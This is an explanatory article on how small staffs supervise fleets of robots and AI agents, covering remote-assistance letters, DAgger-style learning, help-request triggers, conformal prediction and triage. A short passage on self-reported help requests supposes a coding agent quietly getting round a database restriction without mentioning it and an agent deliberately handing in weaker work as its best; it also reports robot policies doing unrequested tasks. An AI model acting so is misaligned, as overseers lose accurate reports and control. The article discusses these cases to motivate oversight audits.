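# Supervising Many AI Agents with Few People: Lessons from Robot Fleets

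## How a few operators supervise a fleet

A robot fleet is a group of machines, such as driverless taxis or warehouse arms that pick items from bins, that run the same control software on separate tasks, mostly without human help. The software cannot handle every situation, so companies employ a small staff of remote operators who answer the machines' requests for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the driverless-taxi company had about 70 operators on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars in February 2026. In some fleets, the operators' answers also become training data, so that the machines need less help later. People who run many AI agents at once (programs built on a language model that act by themselves over many steps) have arrived at a similar arrangement.

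Waymo uses "agent" for its human staff, while AI researchers use it for the machine. Below, "operator" means the human and "agent" means the machine.

### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks where the crew has set out the cones in an odd pattern. The cones seem to close a lane, but the software cannot reliably identify which one, so it sends that question to the operators.

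Much of what is public about the seconds after a car requests help comes from letters that seven driverless-vehicle companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. The set opens with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Waymo wrote that its system matches each request with a free operator certified for that type of question. The operator sees live video from the car's exterior cameras next to a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.

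Meanwhile, the car's software keeps making the driving decisions with the information it has. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. If it does not, the operator indicates the closed lane. On average, the answer arrives within seconds of the request. The software checks the advice against the current scene and either uses it or rejects it. The operator then returns to a common pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car. A database records the exchange for audits.

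Other companies do this differently. A car from Motional, another driverless-taxi developer, typically comes to a safe stop before it requests help, and it sends a proposed plan with the request. The operator can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pickup area. Motional's letter also has the plainest description of the last stage of the cycle, in which plans that a human has reviewed can become training data for the whole fleet. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe even if nobody replies. The truck might pull off the freeway to reach a safe state, a condition in which it can wait without causing harm.

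These are the companies' own descriptions, given to a politician, and they leave out some of the most useful numbers. Waymo and the shuttle company May Mobility both treat the frequency of requests as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often their cars need a person. TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, audited Waymo's programme in 2025, including a visit of several days to an operations site. By Waymo's account, the audit confirmed that the operators advise and do not drive, so the mechanics are probably as described.

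Six things in this cycle decide whether a small staff can cope:

- asking: how an agent recognises that it needs help
- ranking: which request the next free operator takes
- waiting: how long the others wait, which limits how many agents one person can cover
- answering: what the operator sees, and what the agent does with the reply
- the operator's condition: what hours of this work do to a person's error rate
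- sharing the correction: how one answer changes the behaviour of every other machine

### Who steps in, and how far

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines a fleet as independent robots that execute the same control policy in parallel environments, whereas the robots in a swarm coordinate on a common objective. A policy is the rule that turns what a robot observes into what it does next. Independence makes supervision simpler, since an operator can help one robot without knowing what the others are doing. But because the robots share a policy, a flaw in it affects all of them. After some of Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, the company recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

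A fleet also needs a rule for when a human gets involved. In human-gated supervision, a person watches the machine and decides when to take over and when to give control back. In agent-gated supervision (roboticists write "robot-gated"), the machine requests help when some criterion is met, and nobody needs to watch it in between. Hoque and colleagues argue that human gating does not scale to large fleets, because people tire and cannot concentrate on many robots at once. Waymo's operators see a car only after it has sent a request. Agent gating depends on the machine's ability to detect its own problems. If a car makes an error with high confidence, it sends no request, and under pure agent gating no operator is watching it.

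In remote assistance, a human advises the machine from a distance while the machine stays in control, whereas in teleoperation the human controls it directly. The distinction matters partly because of delay. Waymo reports a median one-way transmission time of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to its centres abroad. That delay makes little difference when an operator is answering a question about traffic cones, but someone steering a moving car would notice it.

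Most of the seven companies rule out teleoperation. Tesla allows it as a last resort. According to its letter, an operator can take direct control only when a car is stationary or barely moving, and can then drive it at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a borderline case, a tool that lets an operator prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph with fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

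Robotics research tends to assume that operators have more direct control. In the model that Hoque and colleagues built, the operator either teleoperates a robot or resets it after a failure. Their paper lists Waymo and Zoox among the fleets whose robots cede control to remote humans, but both companies now deny that their cars work this way. Findings about people who drive a robot arm by remote control may therefore not hold for people who answer multiple-choice questions sent by a car.

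All these arrangements are forms of shared autonomy, in which a human and a machine divide control of a task and can change the division as they work. The idea is much older than robotaxis. In supervisory control, a long-standing engineering approach, a person sets the goals and monitors a computer that makes the moment-to-moment adjustments. Work on sliding autonomy, also called adjustable autonomy, let robots and people pass control back and forth during a task. Researchers then needed to know when a handover was worthwhile. Hoque and colleagues list several ways to decide, including weighing the benefit of interrupting a person against the disruption, using a second program to filter the robots' requests, and estimating how soon each mobile robot would come to a halt.

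Nearly all of that work assumed that the robot's policy was fixed, so an operator who freed a robot from a corner one day could expect to free it from the same corner the next. Fleet learning instead uses each intervention, meaning any operator action that changes what an agent does, to improve the policy that the whole fleet runs.

### Why recorded demonstrations are not enough

In the simplest form of imitation learning, a developer records skilled people doing the job and pairs each situation with the action the person took. The developer then fits a policy that predicts the action from the situation. This works up to a point, then fails for a reason that more recordings of the same kind do not fix, so a company may also need to collect corrections from machines at work.

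A policy's actions determine what it sees next, so one error can lead to more. Suppose it picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, measured on the situations the human demonstrator encountered. If errors didn't affect later steps, a run of T steps would contain about Tε of them. But one error can carry the machine into a situation the recordings don't cover, and in the worst case every later step is wrong as well. There are T chances for a first error, each with probability ε, and each can lead to up to T wrong steps, which gives up to T²ε expected errors. For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't affect later steps.

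Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as a bound on cost. Let J be the total cost of a run, with the cost of each step between 0 and 1, and let π\* be the expert's policy. A policy π that learned only from the expert's own runs satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

and problems exist in which the extra cost really does grow with the square of T.

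Their remedy is dataset aggregation, or DAgger. In the first round the expert performs the task and the developer trains a policy on the record. In the next round the learner performs the task, mistakes included, and the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken in each situation the learner got into. The developer adds these answers to the earlier data, retrains on everything, and repeats. Over the rounds the data come to cover the situations that the policy itself creates. The bound becomes

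J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε\_N + O(1)

where π̂ is the best policy from the N rounds and ε\_N is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the situations from all of them. The important quantity is u, the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When an expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and errors grow only in proportion to T. When a mistake is beyond repair, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The proof also assumes a well-behaved (strongly convex) measure of error, which the training of large neural networks does not provide, so for modern systems it is better to treat the mathematics as an explanation than as a guarantee.

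In one small experiment, Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track where the kart could fall off at any point. A human expert supplied the steering data, about 1,000 data points per lap. The program that learned only from the expert's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. With an earlier iterative method, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

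In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program served as the expert, the simple learner kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the learner had no example of what to do when pressed up against one. DAgger's later rounds contained many such examples.

An operator who helps a stuck robot does much the same job as the expert in DAgger, because both respond to situations that the learner's own policy led it into. One large difference is that DAgger's expert labels every situation the learner visits, including those where the learner detects no problem. An agent-gated fleet collects answers only where an agent asked for help, so it gets no corrections for mistakes it makes elsewhere.

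### The same arrangement with software agents

By late 2026 a single programmer can run a small fleet from a laptop. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* introduced a screen where a person can start several sessions of the company's coding agent, leave them to work, and step in when one needs attention. Anthropic's documentation describes a list that puts "Ready for review" and "Needs input" above the sessions that are working or finished, and a panel that shows how long a blocked session has been waiting. Some sessions need permission for an action, some have a clarifying question, and some have finished work to review, often as a pull request (a proposed change to the code). In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026), Mac app developer Oskar Groth describes building something similar for himself. One agent per project coordinated the others, and for a while coloured dots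 marked which threads had work ready for his decision, which needed input and which were stuck. His agents made more commits to one app in two weeks than he had in five years, and he calls himself the bottleneck.

Companies are working at a larger scale. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) profiles the team behind Amazon's coding tool Kiro, where engineering director Kathy Kam says effort has shifted towards upfront planning and design. *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (InfoQ, 2026) reports a conference talk in which OpenAI's Brian Yang said his team had built ChatGPT's advertising product with coding agents and no human-written code. The team reviewed pull requests in batches and relied on layers of tests and on sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can damage. Yang still counted unsafe agent actions among the failures. In *Agency as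 a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), Ian Foster concludes more generally that a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds, so oversight means choosing which agents to look at and setting rules for when an agent must pause and ask.

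## How an agent decides to ask for help

A rule for when an agent must pause and ask for help needs a signal, which the software computes as it works, and a threshold at which the agent asks. The simplest signal is whether an action is on a list of what the machine may do by itself. In the set of letters that opens with Interiano, May Mobility explains that its operators suggest or approve driving choices that may take a shuttle outside its pre-approved behaviour. Such a list is easy to check, but it covers only the situations the developer thought of. Robotics researchers have spent the past decade on signals that could cover the rest.

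### Disagreement, doubt and risk

An agent could ask for help when a human would act differently, but finding that out normally means asking the human, which defeats the purpose. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, avoided this by training a second network to predict the disagreement. In their method, SafeDAgger, this network takes the driving policy's internal activity as input and estimates whether the policy's steering differs from an expert's by more than a fixed amount. They set the threshold at a squared difference of 0.0025, which is 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. This classed roughly a fifth of the first training examples as unsafe. Whenever the network predicts a larger difference, the expert drives, and only those moments join the training data.

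Zhang and Cho tested this in a racing simulator, on three tracks that the policy had not trained on. Even a policy that had learned only from recordings drove perfectly with the expert as backup, and the expert was in control for 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly alone. The expert was a rule-based program that could take over instantly. A person would need warning, so Zhang and Cho also trained a version that predicted disagreement one second ahead, and saw a similar trend.

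However, disagreement is a poor measure of danger. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) pointed out that a deviation from the expert matters much more beside a wall than in open space, so a single threshold is too lax near the wall and too strict away from it. A learner can also agree with the expert by chance. In the paper's pendulum simulation, this happened in scattered, often dangerous regions far from the training data, and a disagreement rule left the learner in control there.

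One signal, called doubt, measures how unfamiliar a situation is. The developer trains several networks on the same job (ten for the pendulum, five for a simulated running robot) and compares their outputs. The networks produce similar outputs near the training examples, but they generalize differently to unfamiliar situations, so their outputs vary more there. The learner may act only if this variance is below one threshold and its disagreement with the expert, measured as the distance between their actions, is below another. Measuring disagreement requires the expert's actual action, so only the doubt check works without an expert supervising. On the running robot, doubt alone produced better learners than disagreement alone for the same loss of performance during training.

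An agent that asks for help only when it is in doubt can miss situations that are familiar but dangerous. Menda and colleagues assumed that experts keep away from danger, and they listed as an open problem tasks with a bottleneck, where the expert has to pass close to failure every time. For example, a robot that threads rings over pegs has often seen the tight fit, so its networks may all agree on a movement that jams the ring. The threshold for asking is also difficult to design in advance, according to *CubeDAgger* (2025), which proposes training the networks so that their disagreement stays at or below a preset level.

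All this concerns when to start an intervention. When to end it matters as well, because each handover costs the operator time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, write the operator's burden as

B = L·C + D

where C is the number of switches between robot and human control, L is the time that one switch takes, and D is the time spent on the help itself. Ten interventions of two actions each involve 20 switches and cost 20L + 20. Two interventions of ten actions cost 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as ten actions, that is 220 units against 60 for the same amount of help.

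SafeDAgger uses one threshold in both directions, so control can switch back and forth rapidly. LazyDAgger uses two. It gives a person control when predicted disagreement passes a high threshold and takes control back only when disagreement falls below a lower one. While the person is in control, it measures disagreement directly instead of predicting it, by comparing the person's action with the one the policy would have chosen. This cut switches by 60% compared with SafeDAgger, both on three simulated movement tasks and on a physical robot handling fabric, where the success rate was also higher. LazyDAgger still uses SafeDAgger's signal to start an intervention, however, so it misses the same cases.

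The bottleneck problem got its own signal in Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*. Their robot computes novelty, which is the same ensemble variance as before, and also risk:

Risk = 1 − Q

where Q is a learned estimate of the probability that the current policy will reach its goal from here, discounted for slow success. The robot asks if either number is too high. In place of hand-tuned thresholds, the operator names a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the software sets each threshold at the level that only the top 1% of previously visited states exceeded. In the main test novelty triggered a switch in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, so the two together came to nearly double the nominal figure. A budget of this kind fixes roughly how often robots ask, but it does not limit how many failures get through. A nearly perfect fleet and a bad one would both ask about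 1% of the time.

The team compared the methods on the ring-and-peg task in simulation. They also had ten people each supervise three of these simulated robots and play a memory card game between requests. Under the "human-gated" method, the person watched all three robots and did not play the game.

| Method | Successes alone after training (of 100) | Successes with help available (of 20) | Interventions per session, three robots | Tasks completed per session |
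|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-gated | 57 | 20 | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 22.1 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 7.9 | 9.2 |

Without either the novelty signal or the risk signal, ThriftyDAgger's 73 successes fell to 49. The LazyDAgger row shows why a method shouldn't be judged by its interruption count alone. LazyDAgger interrupted people less than half as often as SafeDAgger, but its robots failed nine times in 20 even with help available, presumably because they did not ask when it mattered. The laboratory that ran the comparison also designed two of the methods, and there were ten participants, so I trust the ranking of the methods more than the size of the differences between them.

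### Signals inside large robot policies

Those policies were small networks that each did one task. Many newer robots run vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements and can attempt many tasks. Training ten copies of such a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers look for signs of trouble within a single copy. *SentryVLA* (2026) lists several signals in use, including the model's calibrated confidence and the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible outputs.

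Raw output probabilities are weak evidence that a robot is failing. *SAFE* (2025) compares detectors by the chance that a failed run gets a higher alarm score than a successful one, so guessing scores 50%. On tasks the detectors had not trained on, four measures based on output probabilities averaged between 54% and 62%. A small network that takes the robot model's internal features as input reached 78%, which means it still ranked more than one in five pairs of runs the wrong way round. It works because the features move into much the same region when a run goes wrong, whatever the task.

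In *Assistron* (2026), the robot gives a person control of the gripper when the arm goes from reaching towards an object to fine physical contact, without estimating its confidence. This applies the bottleneck idea as a fixed rule, so the robot will also call a person for every grasp it could have managed alone.

### Asking when several options remain plausible

All these detectors need a threshold, and a developer who picks one by hand cannot tell what error rate it will produce. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to set the threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that use a language model to plan. In their system, KnowNo, the model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives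 each of the five a probability.

To see how the threshold is set, suppose a developer has nine past tasks and knows the probability the model assigned to the right option in each: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The developer wants a threshold that keeps the right option at least 80% of the time.

1. Subtract each probability from 1 to get an error score. The scores run from 0.05 up to 0.90.
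2. Multiply the number of tasks plus one by the target: 10 × 0.8 = 8. Take the eighth-smallest score, which is 0.70. (If the product is not a whole number, round it up.)
3. On a new task, keep every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose among them.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls. The model gives 0.50 to the plastic one and 0.35 to the metal one. Both scores pass the 0.30 cutoff, so the robot asks for help. On another task, the best option gets 0.80 and the runner-up 0.12. Only the best option passes, so the robot goes ahead. If the developer raises the target to 90%, the calculation picks the ninth score, the cutoff drops to 0.10, and the robot asks about the second task too.

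The method works because of a simple fact about ranks. If the new task comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its error score is equally likely to take any of the ten places among them, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of landing at or below the eighth. In general, for a tolerated error rate ε,

P(the right option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

and this holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that had a bias towards the last two answer letters. It still met the 85% target, but only by asking in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better-behaved model from Google. A poorly calibrated model pays for the guarantee with the operator's time.

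The robots needed frequent help throughout the experiments. A robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's partly hidden preferences succeeded in 74% of trials, close to its 75% target, compared with 38% without help. To do so, it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary work should need fewer questions, but a small staff could not support a large fleet that asked nearly that often.

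### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over all tasks, including the ones where a person helped. A robot with an 85% success target might ask for help on 67 of 100 tasks. The guarantee allows 15 failures, and all 15 could be among the 33 tasks where the robot acted without asking. Almost half of its unaided decisions would then be wrong, even though the guarantee was met. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the error rate was this high, but an organisation that wants to know how reliable its agents are when they don't ask for help has to measure that separately.

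It also assumes that the person answers correctly, which tired people do not always do, and it covers the choice of plan but not the execution. In an office kitchen, Ren and colleagues' robot ended up with the right plan 87% of the time and completed the task 76% of the time.

A conformal guarantee can limit false alarms instead of missed failures. *SAFE* calibrates its alarm on successful runs, so its guarantee limits how often a successful run triggers the alarm, but not how many failures the alarm misses. A buyer told that a help trigger has a "95% guarantee" should ask which of these two errors the figure refers to.

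The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that new tasks resemble the old ones. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE's method on a real robot arm after changing the objects, clutter, lighting and starting positions. The test used F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught. With one robot policy, the detector scored 0.41, while a rule that always predicts failure would have scored 0.73, partly because most of the runs failed. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data raised the detector's score to 0.54, still below the rule's. With another policy, the detector scored 0.81 after the same change, compared with 0.77 for the rule.

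Conditions also change when the agent improves. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, recalibrate the threshold for asking for help after each round of learning, because the retrained policy behaves differently from the one used to set the threshold. In a fleet that learns from its operators, each update may therefore make the old threshold unsuitable.

The system also improves on KnowNo by separating two reasons for asking for help. The robot samples ten possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. A model that reads images and text then judges which outcomes fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra choice. If conformal prediction keeps only one outcome, the robot acts. If it keeps several, the instruction is ambiguous and the robot asks a question. If it keeps only "none of the above", the robot lacks the skill and asks a person to take over.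 Ensemble uncertainty doesn't distinguish these cases, and it can also be high when nothing is wrong, because there are several good ways to pick up a cup.

In three small tests, people had to intervene for 5% to 6% of a run, compared with 16% to 27% for EnsembleDAgger and 6% to 20% when a person watched and decided when to step in. The 5% to 6% figure is a little generous, because Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step of human effort. Still, answering a question about which bin to use takes less time than steering an arm, and most agents that need a human probably only need a question answered.

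### Asking too much and asking too little

Any threshold for asking for help trades needless requests against missed failures, and as agents improve, each failure caught comes with more needless requests. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 tasks and would fail at 20. A detector catches 18 of the 20 failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 980 tasks, so operators receive 116 requests, 98 of them unnecessary. If the agents improve until they would fail at only five tasks, the same detector still raises about 100 false alarms but catches only four or five failures.

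Time pressure adds to over-asking. A person needs some seconds to answer, so the machine has to send its request before it is clear whether it needs help. Waymo told the Senate that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone replies, which fits this pattern. These requests may add little work if the car withdraws them before an operator starts to look. Otherwise, the operator spends time on a scene that no longer needs attention. Waymo has not published figures on how often this happens, and its statement does not show how many of the remaining requests were necessary.

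Operators can see from the queue when agents ask for help too often, but they see nothing when an agent should have asked and did not. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six recent robot policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. The right response was to stay still. All six started moving in every episode, and five completed a task nobody had requested, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove, in 30% to 94% of episodes. Instructions that described impossible actions led two versions of Nvidia's GR00T policy to do an unrequested task in 61% to 73% of episodes.

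The cause lies in the training data. Each example pairs an instruction with a demonstration of someone doing the task, and some developers even delete the moments when the robot stands still. The policy never sees an example in which waiting is correct. Jang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the six policies.
- A gate compared the movement planned for the given instruction with the movement planned for an empty one, and held the arm if the two were nearly equal. It worked on empty and meaningless instructions for five of the six.
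- Retraining one policy with examples of holding still ended the unrequested tasks on such inputs, though the arm still drifted and still set off on impossible instructions.

The result is from simulation, but the mechanism is general. An agent that has learned only from completed work has had no practice at stopping to ask for help, and training that rewards it for needing fewer interventions could make it even less likely to stop.

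### When the agent writes its own request

A language-model agent can say that it is unsure, but tests in robotics suggest that this is an unreliable signal. Ren and colleagues asked their planning model to say whether it was "certain" or "uncertain", and separately to list the options it considered plausible. Neither method let the user control the error rate, and the listing method did worst of all. Yuan and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to state probabilities for its options. It was often overconfident, and the right option was missing from sets built from those probabilities. When the model reasoned step by step first, it overestimated the ambiguity, and in some tests the robot asked for clarification nearly every time.

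Gemini 2.0 Flash is far behind the models that run coding agents in late 2026, so the rates may not apply to them. The more useful finding is that the rates depend on the prompt's wording. If one change to the prompt can turn an agent that seldom asks for help into one that nearly always does, a company cannot assume that its agents ask when they are likely to be wrong. It can test this much as Yuan and colleagues did, by mixing clear tasks with deliberately ambiguous ones and counting how often the agents stop on each kind. It can also record how confident the agents say they are and compare that with the results of later review.

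Conformal prediction could in principle work for software agents too. But it needs the model's probabilities, which not every provider exposes, and a set of labelled tasks that resemble current work. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 multi-step examples. A company could spare that time, but keeping the examples representative would be harder because the models, tools and codebases change every few weeks.

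In SafeDAgger, a network separate from the driving policy decides when to request help, whereas in most software agents the model that does the work also makes that decision. The agent's help requests are therefore self-reports, and it may correctly recognize an obstacle but still not report it.

A coding agent that cannot get access to a database it needs may find another way in, finish the task and never mention the restriction. An agent given work that its training has made it reluctant to do may hand in a weaker version as if it were its best. If it had openly refused, a human would at least have known that something needed attention.

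Better calibration would not fix either problem, because calibration adjusts a signal that the agent sends, and here the agent sends none.

### Auditing the agents that did not ask

The remedy is to check a random sample of the work that nobody flagged. Aurora wrote in its letter that it records and reviews its remote assistance sessions. This is good practice, but a session starts only when an operator opens the tool, so reviewing sessions reveals little about the trips or tasks that produced no request. Checking cases that look suspicious helps more, but whoever or whatever selects them can miss problems too. Random selection doesn't depend on anyone's suspicion or on the agent's honesty.

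Suppose a company's agents finish 1,000 tasks a day without asking for help, and a reviewer checks 50 of them at random. If two contain serious mistakes, the best estimate is a 4% error rate, or 40 bad tasks that day. But the sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 14%, so a useful estimate takes a week or two of audits. If 300 audits turn up no mistakes, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. At ten minutes each, 50 audits take one person a little over eight hours. The company can check high-stakes tasks more often, as long as every task has a known chance of being selected and the agents cannot tell which ones a person will read.

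Audits also supply data that the triggers don't. Labels from a random sample let both the policy and the detector learn from mistakes that went unnoticed, and they show when the work has changed enough that a threshold no longer fits.

Audits will still miss some failures. A reviewer who reads one mediocre piece of work cannot tell whether the agent was unable to do better or did not try. To find out, a company would have to run some tasks twice, under different descriptions, and compare the results. Audits also cannot undo an agent's actions. For irreversible actions, such as deleting a customer's records or sending money, a fixed list like May Mobility's is still the better trigger for asking for help, because it works whether or not the agent is uncertain.

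## Which request is answered first

When more agents need help than there are free operators, the requests need triage, which means ranking them so that the next free operator takes the one where help is worth most. Two simple orders are "first come, first served" and "most urgent first". Both can go wrong because neither accounts for how long a request will occupy the operator.

### Delay cost and handling time

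Suppose two agents are waiting, and each loses work until an operator has finished with its request. For request A, 1 unit of work is lost per minute, and the operator needs 1 minute to deal with it. For request B, 12 units are lost per minute, and the operator needs 6 minutes.

- If the operator starts with B, it takes 6 minutes and costs 6 × 12 = 72. A is finished after 7 minutes and costs 7. The total is 79.
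- If the operator starts with A, it costs 1. B is finished after 7 minutes and costs 7 × 12 = 84. The total is 85.

The better order comes from dividing each request's cost per minute by its handling time and serving the highest result first. A scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1 and B scores 12 ÷ 6 = 2, so B goes first. If B needed 15 minutes, its score would drop to 0.8 and A should go first, even though B's cost per minute would still be 12 times A's.

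The reason is simple. Take any two neighbouring requests in a queue, with costs per minute c₁ and c₂ and handling times t₁ and t₂. Serving request 1 first makes request 2 wait t₁ minutes longer, which costs c₂t₁. Serving request 2 first costs c₁t₂ instead. Request 1 should therefore go first if

c₁ / t₁ > c₂ / t₂

Swapping any two neighbouring requests that break this rule lowers the total cost, so the best queue has no such pair. Scheduling researchers call this Smith's rule, after a 1956 paper. The rule becomes "shortest job first" when all requests cost the same per minute of waiting, and "most expensive first" when they all take equally long to handle.

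The proof assumes that all the requests are already waiting, that the scheduler knows the handling times, and that costs grow steadily. It also assumes that no agent solves its own problem while waiting, and that helping one agent doesn't affect the others. Most of these assumptions don't hold for robot fleets, so researchers have developed other ways to rank requests.

### Ranking robots that learn from the help

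In a fleet that learns, helping one robot also produces training data for all of them. Hoque and colleagues named this setting Interactive Fleet Learning and described triage as an allocation problem. At each time step, a policy allocates M operators among a much larger number of robots, N. The allocation is a matrix with one row per robot and one column per operator, where an entry is 1 if that operator is helping that robot and 0 otherwise. Each row and column can contain at most one 1, so an operator helps only one robot at a time and no robot has two helpers.

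Help means teleoperation or, if a robot cannot continue (for example because it has fallen over), a hard reset. The aim is to choose the allocations that give the highest return on human effort (ROHE):

ROHE = E[ (M / N) × R / (1 + H) ]

- R is the total reward that all the robots earn over the whole run.
- H is the total time that operators spend helping, which is the number of 1s in all the matrices added together.
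- M / N adjusts for the ratio of operators to robots.
- The 1 prevents division by zero if nobody helps at all.
- E means the average over the ways a run could turn out.

In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and H was measured in hundreds of time steps. If 100 robots with 10 operators complete 1,000 tasks and receive 5,000 steps of help, the ROHE is 0.1 × 1,000 / 51, or about 2. If a better ranking lets the robots complete the same number of tasks with 2,500 steps of help, the ROHE rises to about 3.8.

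Hoque and colleagues' method, Fleet-DAgger, repeats this loop:

1. The software gives each robot a priority score, based on its situation and the current policy.
2. An operator who is resetting a robot stays until the reset is complete. An operator who is teleoperating stays for at least a minimum time.
3. The software sorts the other robots by score.
4. Each free operator takes the highest-scoring robot that has no helper. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if an operator is free.
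5. Everyone acts for one step, the operators' actions join the training data, and the loop starts again.

Requiring operators to stay with a robot for a minimum time stops them from jumping between robots. In simulation, a minimum of five steps gave a higher return on human effort (ROHE) than a minimum of one or 20. With a one-step minimum, operators left too early, and with minimums longer than five steps they stayed after the robot no longer needed help.

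A designer can change the priority score that determines which robot gets help first. Hoque and colleagues proposed a rule called C.U.R., for constraint, uncertainty and risk. It puts stuck robots first, then those with high uncertainty about what to do, then those likely to get stuck soon. For the first 250 to 2,500 steps, depending on the task, it leaves stuck robots where they are. The policy is still poor at that stage, so operators help more by demonstrating the task than by freeing robots that are likely to fail again.

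They compared it with four baselines. One only reset stuck robots, and another chose robots at random. The other two adapted the EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger signals, and helped stuck robots only after robots with high scores.

### What the Fleet-DAgger experiments found

The main experiment had 100 simulated robots and 10 simulated supervisors, and ran for 10,000 time steps with three random seeds. A two-legged robot and a four-legged robot (Anymal) had to walk without falling, and a robot hand had to turn a cube without dropping it. The supervisors were programs that had already learned these tasks. On all three tasks, C.U.R. had the highest ROHE, up to 8.8 times that of a baseline, and the most completions.

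However, that figure is the largest gap, and some baselines were weak. Results were more mixed in a follow-up test, in which the team ran the robots' learned policies for another 10,000 steps with operators performing only resets.

| Ranking during training | Successes, two-legged walking | Successes, four-legged walking | Successes, turning a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teleoperation | 0 | 33 | 70 |
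| Random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Uncertain robots first | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Uncertain or likely to fail first | not tested | not tested | 4,296 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| Supervisor program itself | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

Random ranking came close to C.U.R. on two-legged walking and beat it on the cube task. Random selection may have produced more varied training data, although the experiment did not test this. A ranking that makes good immediate use of operators does not necessarily train the best policy.

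Serving stuck robots first also had a drawback on the cube task, where C.U.R. led to more resets than some of the baselines did. Hoque and colleagues suspect that the task was too hard for the robots to learn in the time available, so each reset gave a robot another chance to drop the cube. The same could happen with a software agent that keeps failing at a task. Restarting it each time takes up the operator's time without fixing the problem, so after a few failures it makes more sense to give the task to a person or abandon it.

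The team then tried the method on four real robot arms, which had to push a small cube to a target. Two people supervised them over the internet. C.U.R. again did best on every measure, but only by a small margin.

One likely reason is that risk is harder to predict from camera images than from a simulator's exact data. Another is that people are less consistent than the simulated supervisors were. A person might push the cube left or up when either would work, which raises the robot's uncertainty even though it needs no help. The two humans were also members of the research team, so the trial does not show how well ordinary operators would do.

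The model behind all these results makes several assumptions that matter to anyone running a real operation:

- All operators are equally skilled and behave in the same way.
- They can switch to another robot without any delay.
- They understand the new robot's situation perfectly as soon as they arrive.
- Every reset takes the same amount of time.
- The network adds no delay.

Waymo's system breaks the first assumption by design, since it sends each question to an operator certified for that type. For people who supervise coding agents, the assumption of perfect understanding is probably the least realistic. A reviewer may need several minutes to work out what an agent was trying to do, and a ranking that leaves out this time will switch people between tasks too often.

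### Helping before an agent gets stuck

If the policy is fixed, help has no training value, but requests are still hard to rank. An operator may have to choose between freeing a stuck robot and taking over from one that is still working but about to enter a difficult area.

*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) treated this as a restless bandit problem, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses which of several processes should receive a scarce resource, and the processes keep changing even when they receive nothing. In the paper's model, each robot travels through a series of waypoints. At each one it has a known chance of moving on or getting stuck, and those chances change if an operator takes control.

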